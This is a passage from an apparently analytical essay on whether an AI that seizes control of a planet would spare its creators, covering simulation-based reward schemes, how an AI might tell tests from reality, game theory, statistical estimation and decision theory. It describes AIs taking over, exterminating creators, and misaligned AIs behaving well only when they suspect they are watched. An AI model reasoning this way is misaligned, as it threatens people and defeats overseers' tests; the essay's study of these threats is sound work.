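- sparing its creators: 10 if it is in a simulation and 0 if it is not, so 10p on average
- killing them: 0 if it is in a simulation and 1 if it is not, so 1 − p on average

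Sparing them is better if 10p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if sparing them means giving up C planets in reality and gaining R in a simulation, p must exceed C ÷ (C + R).

A reward can therefore still influence an AI that thinks a simulation is possible but unlikely, though the simulators have to offer it more. If p is 1%, the reward must be more than 99 planets, and if p is one in a million, it must be about a million planets.

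The simulators can also raise p by running more simulations. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilizations like humanity, ten keep control of their AIs and 990 lose it. If each of the ten simulates ten takeovers, there are 100 simulated AIs and 990 real ones. An AI that can't tell which it is, and considers itself equally likely to be any of them, should put p at 100/1,090, or 9.2%. That is just enough, because the break-even condition requires the successful civilizations to hand over more planets than the real AIs give up, and here they hand over 1,000 while the real AIs give up 990. Matolcsi accepts that a low success rate would require more planets from each successful civilization, but thinks the rate would have to be extremely low to put the plan beyond the simulators' means. They might still not want to carry it out.

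The sacrifice may also be much larger than one planet. An AI might want to turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, and if it has to work around the inhabitants, its expansion will start later. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If alien civilizations are also expanding, a year's delay might lose the AI as much as one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would support setting aside one part in ten million for such rewards. That is ten times the loss, so if a single simulated AI received all of it, the threshold would again be 1/11. A cautious AI might lose less, since it would want to think carefully before launching probes it couldn't recall, and could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

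For an AI that cares only about survival, the threshold can be lower. Under Matolcsi's terms, sparing people raises the AI's chance of surviving in a simulation by at least 25 percentage points. If sparing them lowers its chance on a real planet by one percentage point, it should spare them whenever p, the probability that it is in a simulation, is above about 4%.

These thresholds count only simulators who reward an AI for sparing its creators. Soares asks why simulators wouldn't instead reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If another set of simulators, equally likely to exist, gave an AI ten planets for killing everyone, the two offers would cancel out. Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this point in history will think first of the descendants of a species like humanity, who have at least as good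 a reason to run the simulation as anyone else. He admits that the AI might think of so many other motives that it gives up guessing what the simulators want. It might also refuse to give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it has never met, as many shrewd people would.

### Recognizing reality

Soares thinks an AI would know when it had reached the real world. He was responding to a different plan, in which people would train a young AI in increasingly complex games so that it was never sure whether it had left them. He gives several reasons:

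- Reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run. It is also the first world in which the AI can trace the hardware it runs on back to the things that produced it.
- Some events are hard to fake. If a superintelligent AI makes clever trades on the world's stock markets, it may be impossible to work out how the markets would respond without simulating the brains of the people who trade on them.
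- Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If the AI gets a correct answer, somebody must have had the computing power to find it.

Matolcsi agrees that people couldn't fool a superintelligence with present technology, but says this is no evidence about simulators with the resources of many galaxies. The stock market argument looks weak against such simulators because they could simulate the traders. On Bostrom's estimates, a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human thought in a fraction of a second. The factoring problem would also be only a small obstacle, since they could do the calculation on their own hardware and give the AI the answer.

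The argument from computing power is stronger because it gets better with time. Even a very rich civilization couldn't keep up for long with an AI that was filling planets with computers. Matolcsi's deadline addresses this by requiring the AI to bind itself while simulating it still takes little computation.

Matolcsi adds that the simulators could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking, and that the AI can't know what kinds of computing or physics exist outside the simulation. The simulators could, for example, make simulated AIs underestimate the chance that a civilization like humanity keeps control of its AI. A real AI that arrived at a low estimate would then have reason to distrust that estimate. This could make the reward scheme more effective, but any editing of an AI's mind would spoil the simulation as a measurement.

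The simulators' ethics could also help an AI work out that it isn't in a simulation. Matolcsi wants every being they create to be glad, in the end, that it exists. If possible, the simulated humans would be played by volunteers from outside or would have no experiences at all, but the AI can't be played by an actor. If the simulators refused on principle to create AIs with feelings, any real AI that had feelings would know it wasn't in a simulation. Matolcsi therefore allows AIs with feelings, but rules out any that could never be satisfied with having existed. A permanently miserable AI could then infer that decent simulators would not have made it, and conclude that it was free to kill everyone.

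In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) see no obstacle in principle to fooling an AI, because it receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulator could reproduce. The practical difficulty depends on how much the AI interacts with the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program that decides how much to give to a charity, and a third person runs both programs on a secure computer. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't tell a trial run from the real one. If the programs also had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts to make the donations, the third person would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. An AI taking over a planet interacts with nearly everything on it, so it would be among the hardest to fool.

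They suggest asking whether any agent is advanced enough to do a given task but simple enough for someone to simulate without its noticing. In Matolcsi's plan, the task is taking over the world. Whether such an AI exists depends on how much more intelligence it takes to expose an extremely capable simulator than to take over the world.

AI models were already noticing some tests in 2025. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe an evaluation in which Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, correctly recognized that it was being tested. But a model that notices a test may still be unable to tell tests from ordinary use. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would be acting on the same belief in both settings, and its behavior in tests could still be a good guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

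An AI might also find conclusive evidence about whether it is in a test only some of the time. Chen and colleagues find that tests can still screen out misaligned AIs that have partial information about this. But Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues use a version of the same model to describe an exception. If real situations are likely to contain conclusive evidence that they are real, a misaligned AI that has seen none will infer that it is probably in a test and behave well. It will pass every test, so adding more tests won't reveal that it is misaligned.

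The exception could easily apply to the Earth AI if Soares is right that an AI in the real world can eventually tell that it isn't in a simulation. Observers might then see every simulated AI spare its creators, while real AIs spare theirs only until they are sure that nobody is watching. The commitment in Matolcsi's plan would prevent this if it really is permanent.

### Games in which one player can simulate another

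The formal research on simulation mostly deals with agents that are about to do business with each other. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, it will make a profit of $50,000 for her and Bobble to split, but if it is dishonest, Bobble will keep all $150,000. Bobble would gain by cheating, so Alice keeps her money in the bank and neither earns anything.

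Suppose that Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always simulated it, Bobble would always be honest, and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would cheat. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

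If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates five times out of six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by cheating more. Bobble responds to the lower cost by cheating less often, and if a simulation costs $1,000, it cheats only 1% of the time.

This result requires that the AI either never learns that Alice has simulated it or can't react if it does. Alice must also simulate the same program she will later deal with. A distant observer can't meet the second condition, since it doesn't have the Earth AI's code and must rely on AIs of the same kind.

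Simulation can also make both sides worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two business partners succeed only if the first can keep a password secret from the second. If the second partner could simulate the first choosing the password, the first would foresee the theft and refuse to start the business.

In the savings example, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider what happens if she learns only how likely it is to be honest. Here Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, gaining $20,000 if it is honest and losing the whole loan if it is not. If she finds that it is honest 99% of the time, she will still lend, so Bob has no reason to make it more honest than that. By the same reasoning, he can lower its honesty to about 83%, where she barely breaks even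 on the loan and can't recover what she paid for the simulation. She therefore has no reason to simulate the robot, and without the simulation she won't lend.

A kind-level estimate is a probability of this sort. If observers treat AIs well whenever the estimate is above some threshold, AIs as a group have no reason to exceed it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues find that simulation helps again if Alice has an intermediate option, such as a safer arrangement with lower profits for both sides. Bob then has to keep the robot honest about 88% of the time, because below that she would switch to the safer arrangement and he would earn less. By analogy, observers would give AIs a stronger incentive if they rewarded them in steps instead of using a single threshold.

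When A and B can each simulate the other, A's simulation of B will simulate A, which will simulate B, and so on forever. In 2019, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution for programs that treat the other program as they predict it will treat them. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so eventually one of the nested programs does this and the chain ends.

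Kovarik and colleagues use a similar method in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two AI agents first watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. If the simulated agents had no simulation to watch, the agents that had watched one would know that they were real and that their choices couldn't influence each other, so they would defect.

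Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time the device is about to run another simulation, it has a 1% chance of refusing, so the chain eventually stops. The agents in the innermost simulation choose first and the real agents choose last, after seeing everything that happened in the simulations. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

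An agent about to choose knows how many simulations are below it but not how many are above, and the chance that it is real is only 1%. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, mutual defection is worth 1, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5. Suppose also that both agents cooperate until they see a defection below them and then defect. An agent that cooperates expects 3. If it defects instead, it gets 5 if it is real. Otherwise, every agent above it will defect, and its real counterpart will get 1. Defecting therefore averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, so the agent should cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperation would be stable even if the device refused half the time.

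Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. It has the same drawbacks, since both agents may still defect and one may be able to extort an unfair deal from the other. But agents that follow CDT can accept the reason to cooperate, which is that someone may see their choice and respond to it.

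The method depends on the agents not knowing how many layers there will be. If they knew there would be exactly three simulations, an agent that had watched three would know it was real and would defect. An agent that had watched two would expect this and defect as well, and so on down to the first. A civilization that simulates young AIs would have a similar problem if the AIs could work out how much computing power the civilization was willing to use. Once simulating an AI's world would take more than that, the AI would know nobody was simulating it.

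## Learning by generalizing from other cases

Some observers will know of real AIs that took power from the species that built them. Nobody staged these cases, which is an advantage over simulated ones. A real AI might have suspected that it was in a simulation, but so might the Earth AI, so the suspicion doesn't make these cases a worse guide. However, the observer can only use the cases it happens to find, and it has to decide how much they reveal about an AI it will never see.

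### Estimating a proportion

Suppose an observer knows of 20 AIs that seized control, and that 3 of them spared their creators. The simplest estimate of the chance that another such AI would spare its creators is 3/20, or 15%. But this method gives absurd results when there are very few cases. An observer that knew of only one such AI, which killed its creators, would have to conclude that such AIs never spare their creators.

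Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting from a prior, which represents what the observer believed before it saw any cases. For an unknown proportion, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If k of the n known AIs spared their creators, the estimate for the next one is

(k + a) ÷ (n + a + b)

The prior has the same effect as adding a + b cases, with the AI sparing its creators in a of them. Setting both parameters to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The estimate for 3 cases out of 20 is then 4/22, or about 18%. The observer that knew of only one AI, which killed its creators, would estimate 1/3 instead of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the uniform version in the 18th century while considering how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

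The figure of 18% is very rough. With a uniform prior and these 20 cases, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 5% and 36%. The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. A pessimistic observer with a = 1 and b = 9 would estimate 13%, and an optimistic one with a = 9 and b = 1 would estimate 40%. If they had seen 300 sparing AIs among 2,000, both would estimate about 15%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes this convergence as a partial answer to the charge that Bayesian methods are subjective, but notes that the prior still matters in the short and medium run. Observers with only a few cases may therefore disagree widely without any of them making a mistake.

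### Exchangeability

The rule assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the observer would assign the same probability to a set of outcomes in any order. The observer can then ignore which AI did what and count how often each outcome occurred.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes the observer's information, not a physical property of the cases. Their example is an urn of white and colored balls. Nobody picked the mixture at random, and because each ball is put back, no draw physically affects the next. But someone who doesn't know the mixture learns about it from every draw, and so learns what to expect next. If they treated the draws as independent, they would learn nothing about the 21st from the first 20. In the same way, 20 AIs in separate galaxies can be evidence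 about a 21st even if none of them ever affected another.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti explains why counting known cases helps predict new ones. Believing that an endless series of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable is mathematically equivalent to believing that each case is an independent draw at some fixed but unknown rate. As cases accumulate, the estimate of that rate approaches the observed frequency.

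To apply the estimate to the Earth AI, the observer has to treat it as another random draw from the same population. This is a mistake if the observer knows of a relevant difference. For example, if the three AIs that spared their creators were also the three most recent, the rate may be rising, which a simple count wouldn't show. Or all 20 AIs may have had powerful neighbors that punished extermination. Their behavior would then be a poor guide to what an AI does when it has just taken over a planet and sees no neighbors.

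### Which AIs to count

Every AI belongs to many classes, and the rate at which AIs spare their creators may differ between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. Suppose the observer knows of 60 advanced AIs, and 40 of them never seized control, so their creators are still alive and free. The table applies the proportion rule, with a uniform prior, to three possible classes.

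| Reference class | Creators alive and free | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced AIs | 43 of 60 | 71% | 59–81% |
| AIs that seized control | 3 of 20 | 18% | 5–36% |
| AIs that seized control after training on their creators' writings | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |

The broadest class is easy to reject, because the question is what an AI does once it has its creators in its power, and two-thirds of the AIs in that class never did. Choosing between the other two classes is harder. Training on people's writings might give an AI some attachment to people, or at least a detailed idea of what they value. That is a reason to treat such AIs separately, but four cases are very few to generalize from.

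The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This leaves open how many cases make the statistics reliable, and it doesn't help when two narrow classes overlap. For example, the Earth AI might have learned from its creators' writings and been built in a race between rival companies. The observer might have good statistics on AIs with each feature but none on AIs with both. Some philosophers reply that a probability is always relative to a description, so there is no single true probability. That may be right, but an observer deciding how to treat AIs still has to act on some probability.

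The observer can compromise by using the broader class as a prior for the narrower one. Of the 16 AIs that seized control without having learned from their creators' writings, one spared its creators, which gives an estimate of 2/18, or 11%. If the observer thinks those AIs are as informative as the four that did learn from the writings, it should pool all 20, which gives 18%. If it thinks they are irrelevant, the estimate is 50%. If it gives the 11% the weight of ten cases, the estimate is 22%. Fortini and Petrone discuss this kind of situation under the name "partial exchangeability", in which cases are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. The observer still has to judge how alike the groups are.

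A distant observer has the advantage of needing only a policy for each kind of AI, so it doesn't have to classify the Earth AI. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concludes that the reference class problem is easier for people who use statistics or machine learning to predict many individual probabilities at once. Purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize the problem across the whole set of predictions, although they can't solve it for a single individual. An observer with thousands of cases could set some aside, predict them using different classifications, and keep the classification that predicted best. The Earth AI would still face the individual problem, because it would have to guess which class the observers put AIs like it in.

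### Predicting values from origins

Bostrom suggested some features to classify by in his 2014 paper, which proposed making an AI defer to alien AIs. He wanted it to listen mainly to those likely to be friendly to humans. The ideal criterion would be "an AI with human-friendly values", but that is very hard to program, so he proposed filters, which are simpler tests for features that tend to accompany such values.

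One kind of filter selects AIs by how they were created. Programmers might believe that an AI based on something like a computer emulation of a whole brain is more likely to be friendly than one produced by genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by variation and selection. They could then count only AIs created in the first way. Bostrom used this belief only as an illustration and did not endorse it. Other filters would use traits of the species that built the AI, such as signs of competence or benevolence. If friendliness depends on how long a civilization takes to get from some evolutionary or historical milestone to its first superintelligence, a filter could also select AIs whose civilizations took a promising length of time.

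Bostrom needed filters that people could write into a program before they understood AI well. A distant observer instead has to find out whether a filter works, which is easy to get wrong with 20 cases. Suppose the observer records 30 yes-or-no features of each AI, each as random as a coin flip and unrelated to how AIs treat their creators. The three sparing AIs will agree on about a quarter of the features, or seven or eight, by chance. About half of the other 17 AIs will share each of these features too. If the observer took one of them seriously and counted only the AIs that had it, its estimate would rise from 18% to about 30%, even though the feature is irrelevant.

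### Which cases get noticed

The way an observer learns of cases may also make them unrepresentative. Suppose half of all AIs that seize control spare their creators, but observers notice only 10% of those that do and 50% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such AIs, observers will notice 50 that spared their creators and 250 that didn't. Only one in six of the AIs they know about will have spared its creators, although the true rate is one in two. As with simulations, a larger sample won't correct the error.

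An observer that knows these chances can correct for them by dividing each count by the chance of being noticed. The 3 sparing AIs become 30 and the 17 others become 34, which raises the estimate from 15% to 47%. Only the ratio between the two chances matters. The corrected estimate is 26% if the others are twice as noticeable instead of five times, and 64% if they are ten times as noticeable. But the observer can't work out the ratio from the cases it noticed. It needs a theory of what makes AIs visible, or a region it has searched so thoroughly that it missed nothing.

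Astronomy has many examples of such biases. Kipping (2025) points out in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* that about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although giants make up less than 1% of stars. Astronomers had confirmed 22 planets around other stars before 2000. Seven were "hot Jupiters", very large planets in tight orbits, although fewer than 1% of Sun-like stars have one.

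The bias is large because volume grows with the cube of distance. If one kind of object is visible twice as far away as another, astronomers can find it in eight times the volume of space. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (Kopparapu, 2026) applies this to the search for signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets. A planet somewhat larger than Earth with a thick hydrogen atmosphere would give a signal about 32 times as strong as an Earth-like planet's when it passed in front of its star, so telescopes could detect it about 32 times as far away. Inhabited planets of that kind could be about 30,000 times rarer than inhabited Earth-like ones and still be equally likely to provide the first detection. By the same rule, AIs that kill their creators need to be visible only 1.7 times as far away as other AIs to be five times as noticeable, as in the example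 above.

Kipping expects the first alien civilization that people detect to be unusually "loud", and quite possibly in a brief or final phase of its existence. The brightest thing humanity could produce today is a global nuclear war. In his simple model, loud phases can account for most first detections even if civilizations spend only a millionth of their time in them, as long as they are more than 10,000 times brighter during those phases. AI takeovers might follow this pattern, since a war with the creators or the dismantling of their planet could be visible from far away, while a peaceful takeover that left the creators alone might not be visible at all. Violent takeovers would then be overrepresented among the cases that observers detect.

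This bias depends on how the observer searches. Kopparapu expects it to be weaker for a planned telescope that will photograph planets directly. The main limit on that telescope may be how close a planet appears to its star, which is unrelated to the strength of the planet's signal. If so, the most common kind of inhabited planet would tend to be found first. An observer that inspected every planet in its own territory would also have little reason to worry about brightness.

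The bias could also go in the other direction. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, raises the possibility that species that advertise themselves tend to get destroyed, and that intelligent species may hide for fear of this. An AI that had exterminated its creators and expected to be punished for it would have a particular reason to hide.

### Expansion and the grabby aliens model

Observers are most likely to meet AIs that spread. The grabby aliens model, mentioned earlier as a reason for the Earth AI to expect to meet others, is the best-known attempt to estimate how common such AIs are. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines grabby civilizations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Quiet civilizations lack at least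 one of these traits.

The model tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life must pass through n very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, the chance that it has done so by a given time grows as the nth power of that time. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues propose that humanity is early because grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and any civilization that arises in empty space must do so before then.

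The grabby civilizations model has three parameters, which are estimated from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, humanity's date of arrival and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. The results suggest that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

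In this model, even conspicuous civilizations can be hard to observe, because a fast-moving frontier arrives soon after its light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light is visible for a billion years before it arrives. At 90% of the speed of light, it is visible for only about 110 million years. Most observers that haven't yet met a grabby civilization will therefore see none, and those that have will mostly know about their neighbors.

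Those neighbors may be a tiny minority. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become grabby for even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. Machine civilizations might also expand without becoming conspicuous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if they do, not seeing a frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. It recommends looking for faint signals and physical artifacts as well as galaxy-sized energy projects.

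A sample that leaves out AIs that don't expand gives a wrong estimate of how often AIs spare their creators only if expansion is related to how AIs treat them. The two might be unrelated, because an AI can leave one planet alone and take the rest of the galaxy, as Matolcsi's reward scheme would allow. But an AI that cares little about resources may have no reason to expand or to harm anyone, and it would be missing from the sample.

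### Vanished creators

Extermination can also destroy the evidence that the creators existed. An observer that finds an AI and no biological species can't easily tell whether the AI killed its creators or they died out for some other reason. Suppose 20 of 100 AIs spared their creators, and the observer can establish what happened in all 20 of those cases but in only 20 of the other 80. If it leaves out the unclear cases, it will conclude that half of all AIs spare their creators, when the true figure is one in five.

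*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) treats a related problem mathematically. It considers how a survey covering a limited period distorts the distribution of lifespans, and shows that the bias disappears if nearly everything that ever came into existence still exists. Civilizations under AI rule are unlikely to meet that condition. A spared species might be detectable for millions of years, but one that died a century after inventing radio would be detectable only for that century, unless it left ruins.

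A further complication is that observers see distant objects as they were long ago. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats this as an opportunity to study earlier stages of development, but warns that more distant objects are harder to observe. An observer 50 million light-years away may see an AI living peacefully beside its creators and conclude that the AI spared them, even though it killed them 49 million years ago.

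### The observer's own history

Every observer knows at least its own case well. If its ancestors built an AI that seized control and spared them, the proportion rule gives an estimate of 2/3. An observer that is itself an AI and killed its creators would get 1/3. Two careful observers in the same universe could therefore start with estimates that differ by a factor of two.

The spared species should be especially wary of generalizing from its own case, because exterminated species do not make estimates. Surviving creators will always find that their own AI spared them, whether AIs usually do so or almost never do. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) describes another distortion, arguing that individuals get a misleading idea of other civilizations from their own because most individuals live in the largest ones. If half of civilizations have a billion members and half have 100 billion, 99% of individuals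 belong to the larger kind. Long-lived spared species could be overrepresented among observers for the same reason.

A single case can sometimes be informative. Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date of arrival to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, and think the estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two. They treat the date as a random draw from the times at which such civilizations begin. That assumption is disputable, but humanity could have arrived at many different times, whereas creators who ask whether their AI killed them can only find that it did not.

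### Cases that influenced each other

Twenty cases provide less information if some of them have a common cause. Suppose one AI broadcast its own code, 15 young civilizations ran it, and each time the AI seized control and killed everyone. The observer should count these 15 of the 17 exterminations as one case. That leaves six independent cases, and in three of them the AI spared its creators, so the estimate rises from 18% to 50%.

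Bostrom's rule of counting only AIs that arose independently would deal with this. He also considered a stricter version that would exclude any AI whose existence the observer could have affected, even just by allowing it to arise. The stricter rule would give a cleaner but smaller sample. If the observer had spent a billion years spreading through space, the rule might exclude nearly every AI nearby, leaving only those the observer knew least about.

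### Whether anyone has such a sample

Humanity has no cases to generalize from. No AI has seized control of a planet, as far as anyone knows, and nobody has found an alien civilization. The study of superintelligence resembles astrobiology in that both are meant to be sciences but have no examples of what they study.

With no cases, the proportion rule returns the prior, a ÷ (a + b). A uniform prior gives 50% only because the calculation started with two possible outcomes. Someone who assigned equal probability to extermination, captivity and freedom would get 33% for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the general difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. A long needle falls at random across a circle, and the problem is to find the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Three equally natural ways of representing ignorance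 about where the needle lands give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

Older civilizations could have many more cases to learn from. In the grabby aliens model, a mature civilization would share borders with perhaps a dozen others, so a sample of around 20 is plausible. It could find more cases by excavating ruins. If only one in 10,000 quiet civilizations ever becomes grabby, each grabby one's territory should contain the remains of thousands of others, some of which may have built AIs. Including these would largely remove the bias toward bright and expansionist cases, but it would still be hard to work out who killed whom from ruins millions of years old.

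An observer that arose early or in an empty region would have to rely on simulated cases instead of real ones. The Earth AI would start with no real cases either, and would have to guess what better-informed observers had found.

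## Whether an unobserved choice is evidence about what observers believe

Distant observers with good samples or simulations may know quite accurately how often AIs spare their creators. They learned this without seeing the Earth AI, and nothing it does can change what they know. The argument that its choice matters anyway has four steps:

1. Observers estimate how often AIs of a certain kind spare their creators, and their estimates are roughly accurate.
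2. The Earth AI is of that kind.
3. If the Earth AI spares its creators, this is evidence that other AIs of its kind usually do the same.
4. The more often those AIs spare their creators, the higher the observers' estimates will be. So the Earth AI's choice is evidence about the estimates.

These steps don't require the AI to affect anybody. Suppose a voter is deciding whether to go out on a wet election day. If she is typical of her party's supporters and stays home, many others are probably staying home too, although none of them can see her. Her decision gives her evidence about the turnout without changing anyone else's vote.

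### What the three theories conclude

Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can accept all four steps and still conclude that the choice is irrelevant, because it can't affect the observers' estimate.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the AI's choice matters if a favorable estimate is more likely given one act than given the other. For example, the probability might be 40% if the AI spares its creators and 20% if it kills them.

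Under functional decision theory (FDT), the Earth AI's choice matters only if the observers' estimate depends on what the AI's decision procedure outputs. It would if some of the AIs the observers studied ran the same procedure.

FDT therefore requires more than EDT does. Suppose AIs differ mainly in the temperament they get from training, and the Earth AI doesn't know its own. Temperament then works like the blood marker in the earlier variant of Newcomb's problem. Sparing its creators would be evidence that the Earth AI is mild and that mild AIs are common, which is a reason to spare them under EDT but not under FDT.

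Defenders of the argument from reputation think an AI that follows CDT would spare people only while it expected this to cause something useful. They think one that follows EDT might or might not spare them, and one that follows FDT would have the strongest motive to do so. That ranking is plausible if many AIs run the same procedure. If the AIs only resemble each other statistically, one that follows EDT has a stronger reason to spare people than one that follows FDT.

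### How much one choice reveals

The proportion rule from the previous section gives the size of the evidential link. Let the AI's prior for the share of AIs that spare their creators be Beta(a, b). It can treat its own choice as one more case:

- If it spares its creators, the expected share among the others is (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1).
- If it kills them, the expected share is a ÷ (a + b + 1).

The difference is 1 ÷ (a + b + 1). With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the expected share is 2/3 if the AI spares its creators and 1/3 if it kills them, so the difference is 1/3.

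This number is also the correlation between any two AIs' choices, as the Earth AI sees it. It doesn't depend on the expected share that spare their creators, which is 50% before the choice in both of the following cases. If a and b are both 0.1, the AI expects nearly all AIs of its kind to act alike but has no idea which way, and the link is 83 percentage points. If both are 50, the AI is fairly sure that about half of them spare their creators, and the link is 1 point.

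Each case the AI learns about adds 1 to a + b. Starting from a uniform prior, the link shrinks quickly:

| Other cases the AI knows | Evidential link, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 20 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The AI's choice is most informative about what observers believe when the AI knows very little and the observers know a great deal. If an observer starts from the same prior and knows n cases, its estimate moves on average n ÷ (n + a + b) times as much as the true share. If the Earth AI knows no cases, its choice shifts the estimate it should expect from the observer by 11 points when the observer knows one case, 30 points when it knows 20, and almost the full 33 when it knows 1,000.

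That is roughly the Earth AI's position just after a takeover, but it may soon change. The AI could simulate young civilizations, and after 1,000 simulated takeovers the link would be a tenth of a point, if the AI trusted the results. A superintelligent AI might also work out from theory how AIs usually behave, which would give it a large a + b without having seen any cases.

The effect can be larger or smaller if observers respond only when their estimate passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and their estimates are exact. For an AI that knows no cases, sparing its creators instead of killing them raises the chance that the share is above the threshold from 25% to 75%. If it knows 1,000 cases, split evenly, the chance rises only from about 48.7% to 51.3%. If 200 of the 1,000 spared their creators, it can be practically certain that the share is below 50%, and its own choice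 makes no noticeable difference.

### Knowing too much

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the effect of knowledge with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. Each can reply C, which gives $2 to every other participant, or D, which gives the sender $5. If everyone replies C, each gets $38, and if everyone replies D, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by replying D.

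But according to the letter, the organizer chose the participants because they think alike about such problems. A participant who replies C therefore has evidence that others will too. Replying C is worth giving up the $5 if it raises each of the other 19 people's chance of replying C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a uniform prior, a participant who knew how four similar people had replied should still reply C, but one who knew how five had replied should reply D.

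Oesterheld's next version illustrates the idea that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A participant takes a postcard marked C to the post office, where a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting replies says that 18 of the other 19 people will reply D. The participant's own reply now gives them almost no new evidence about the others' replies, so they switch to D. Everyone else does the same after hearing a similar prediction, which is why the predictions are correct. They all end up with less money than if the postal worker had said nothing.

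An AI that follows EDT might therefore avoid learning about other AIs. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the chooser pays them $1. A follower of EDT pays, because if they knew what was in the box, they would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque one empty. In the same way, the Earth AI might decide how to treat its creators before simulating any other civilizations, though it can't unlearn what it already knows.

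### Choosing as if before learning

Another reply is that the AI should follow whatever policy it would have chosen before it learned about the others. Philosophers call this being updateless, and the standard example is a coin toss. A perfect predictor says that if the coin lands tails, it will ask you for $100. If the coin lands heads, it will give you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing, but before the toss you would have chosen to pay on tails, since that policy gains you $4,950 on average.

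An updateless Earth AI would choose the policy that looked best before it knew about the 1,000 cases. With a uniform prior, the link would again be 33 points.

This raises the problem of how much knowledge the AI should set aside. An AI trained on human writing knows a great deal before it can make any decisions, including much about how minds work. If it set aside everything, it would lose what it knows about its own goals and couldn't tell which policy served them.

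Oesterheld defends updatelessness by arguing that an agent that reasoned well would precommit to ignoring some of what it later learned. If an AI first considers the matter after learning how other AIs behave, this defense applies only if the AI would have precommitted earlier had it reasoned correctly. Oesterheld mentions justifications that don't rely on precommitment but considers them more complicated and less well established.

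An AI that follows CDT might also want to bind itself, but for a narrower purpose. If someone will copy it tonight and make the copies play the letter game tomorrow, it can cause them all to cooperate by changing itself today. AIs in distant galaxies aren't copies of its future self, so it has no such reason to cooperate with them.

### What an AI can learn from its own mind

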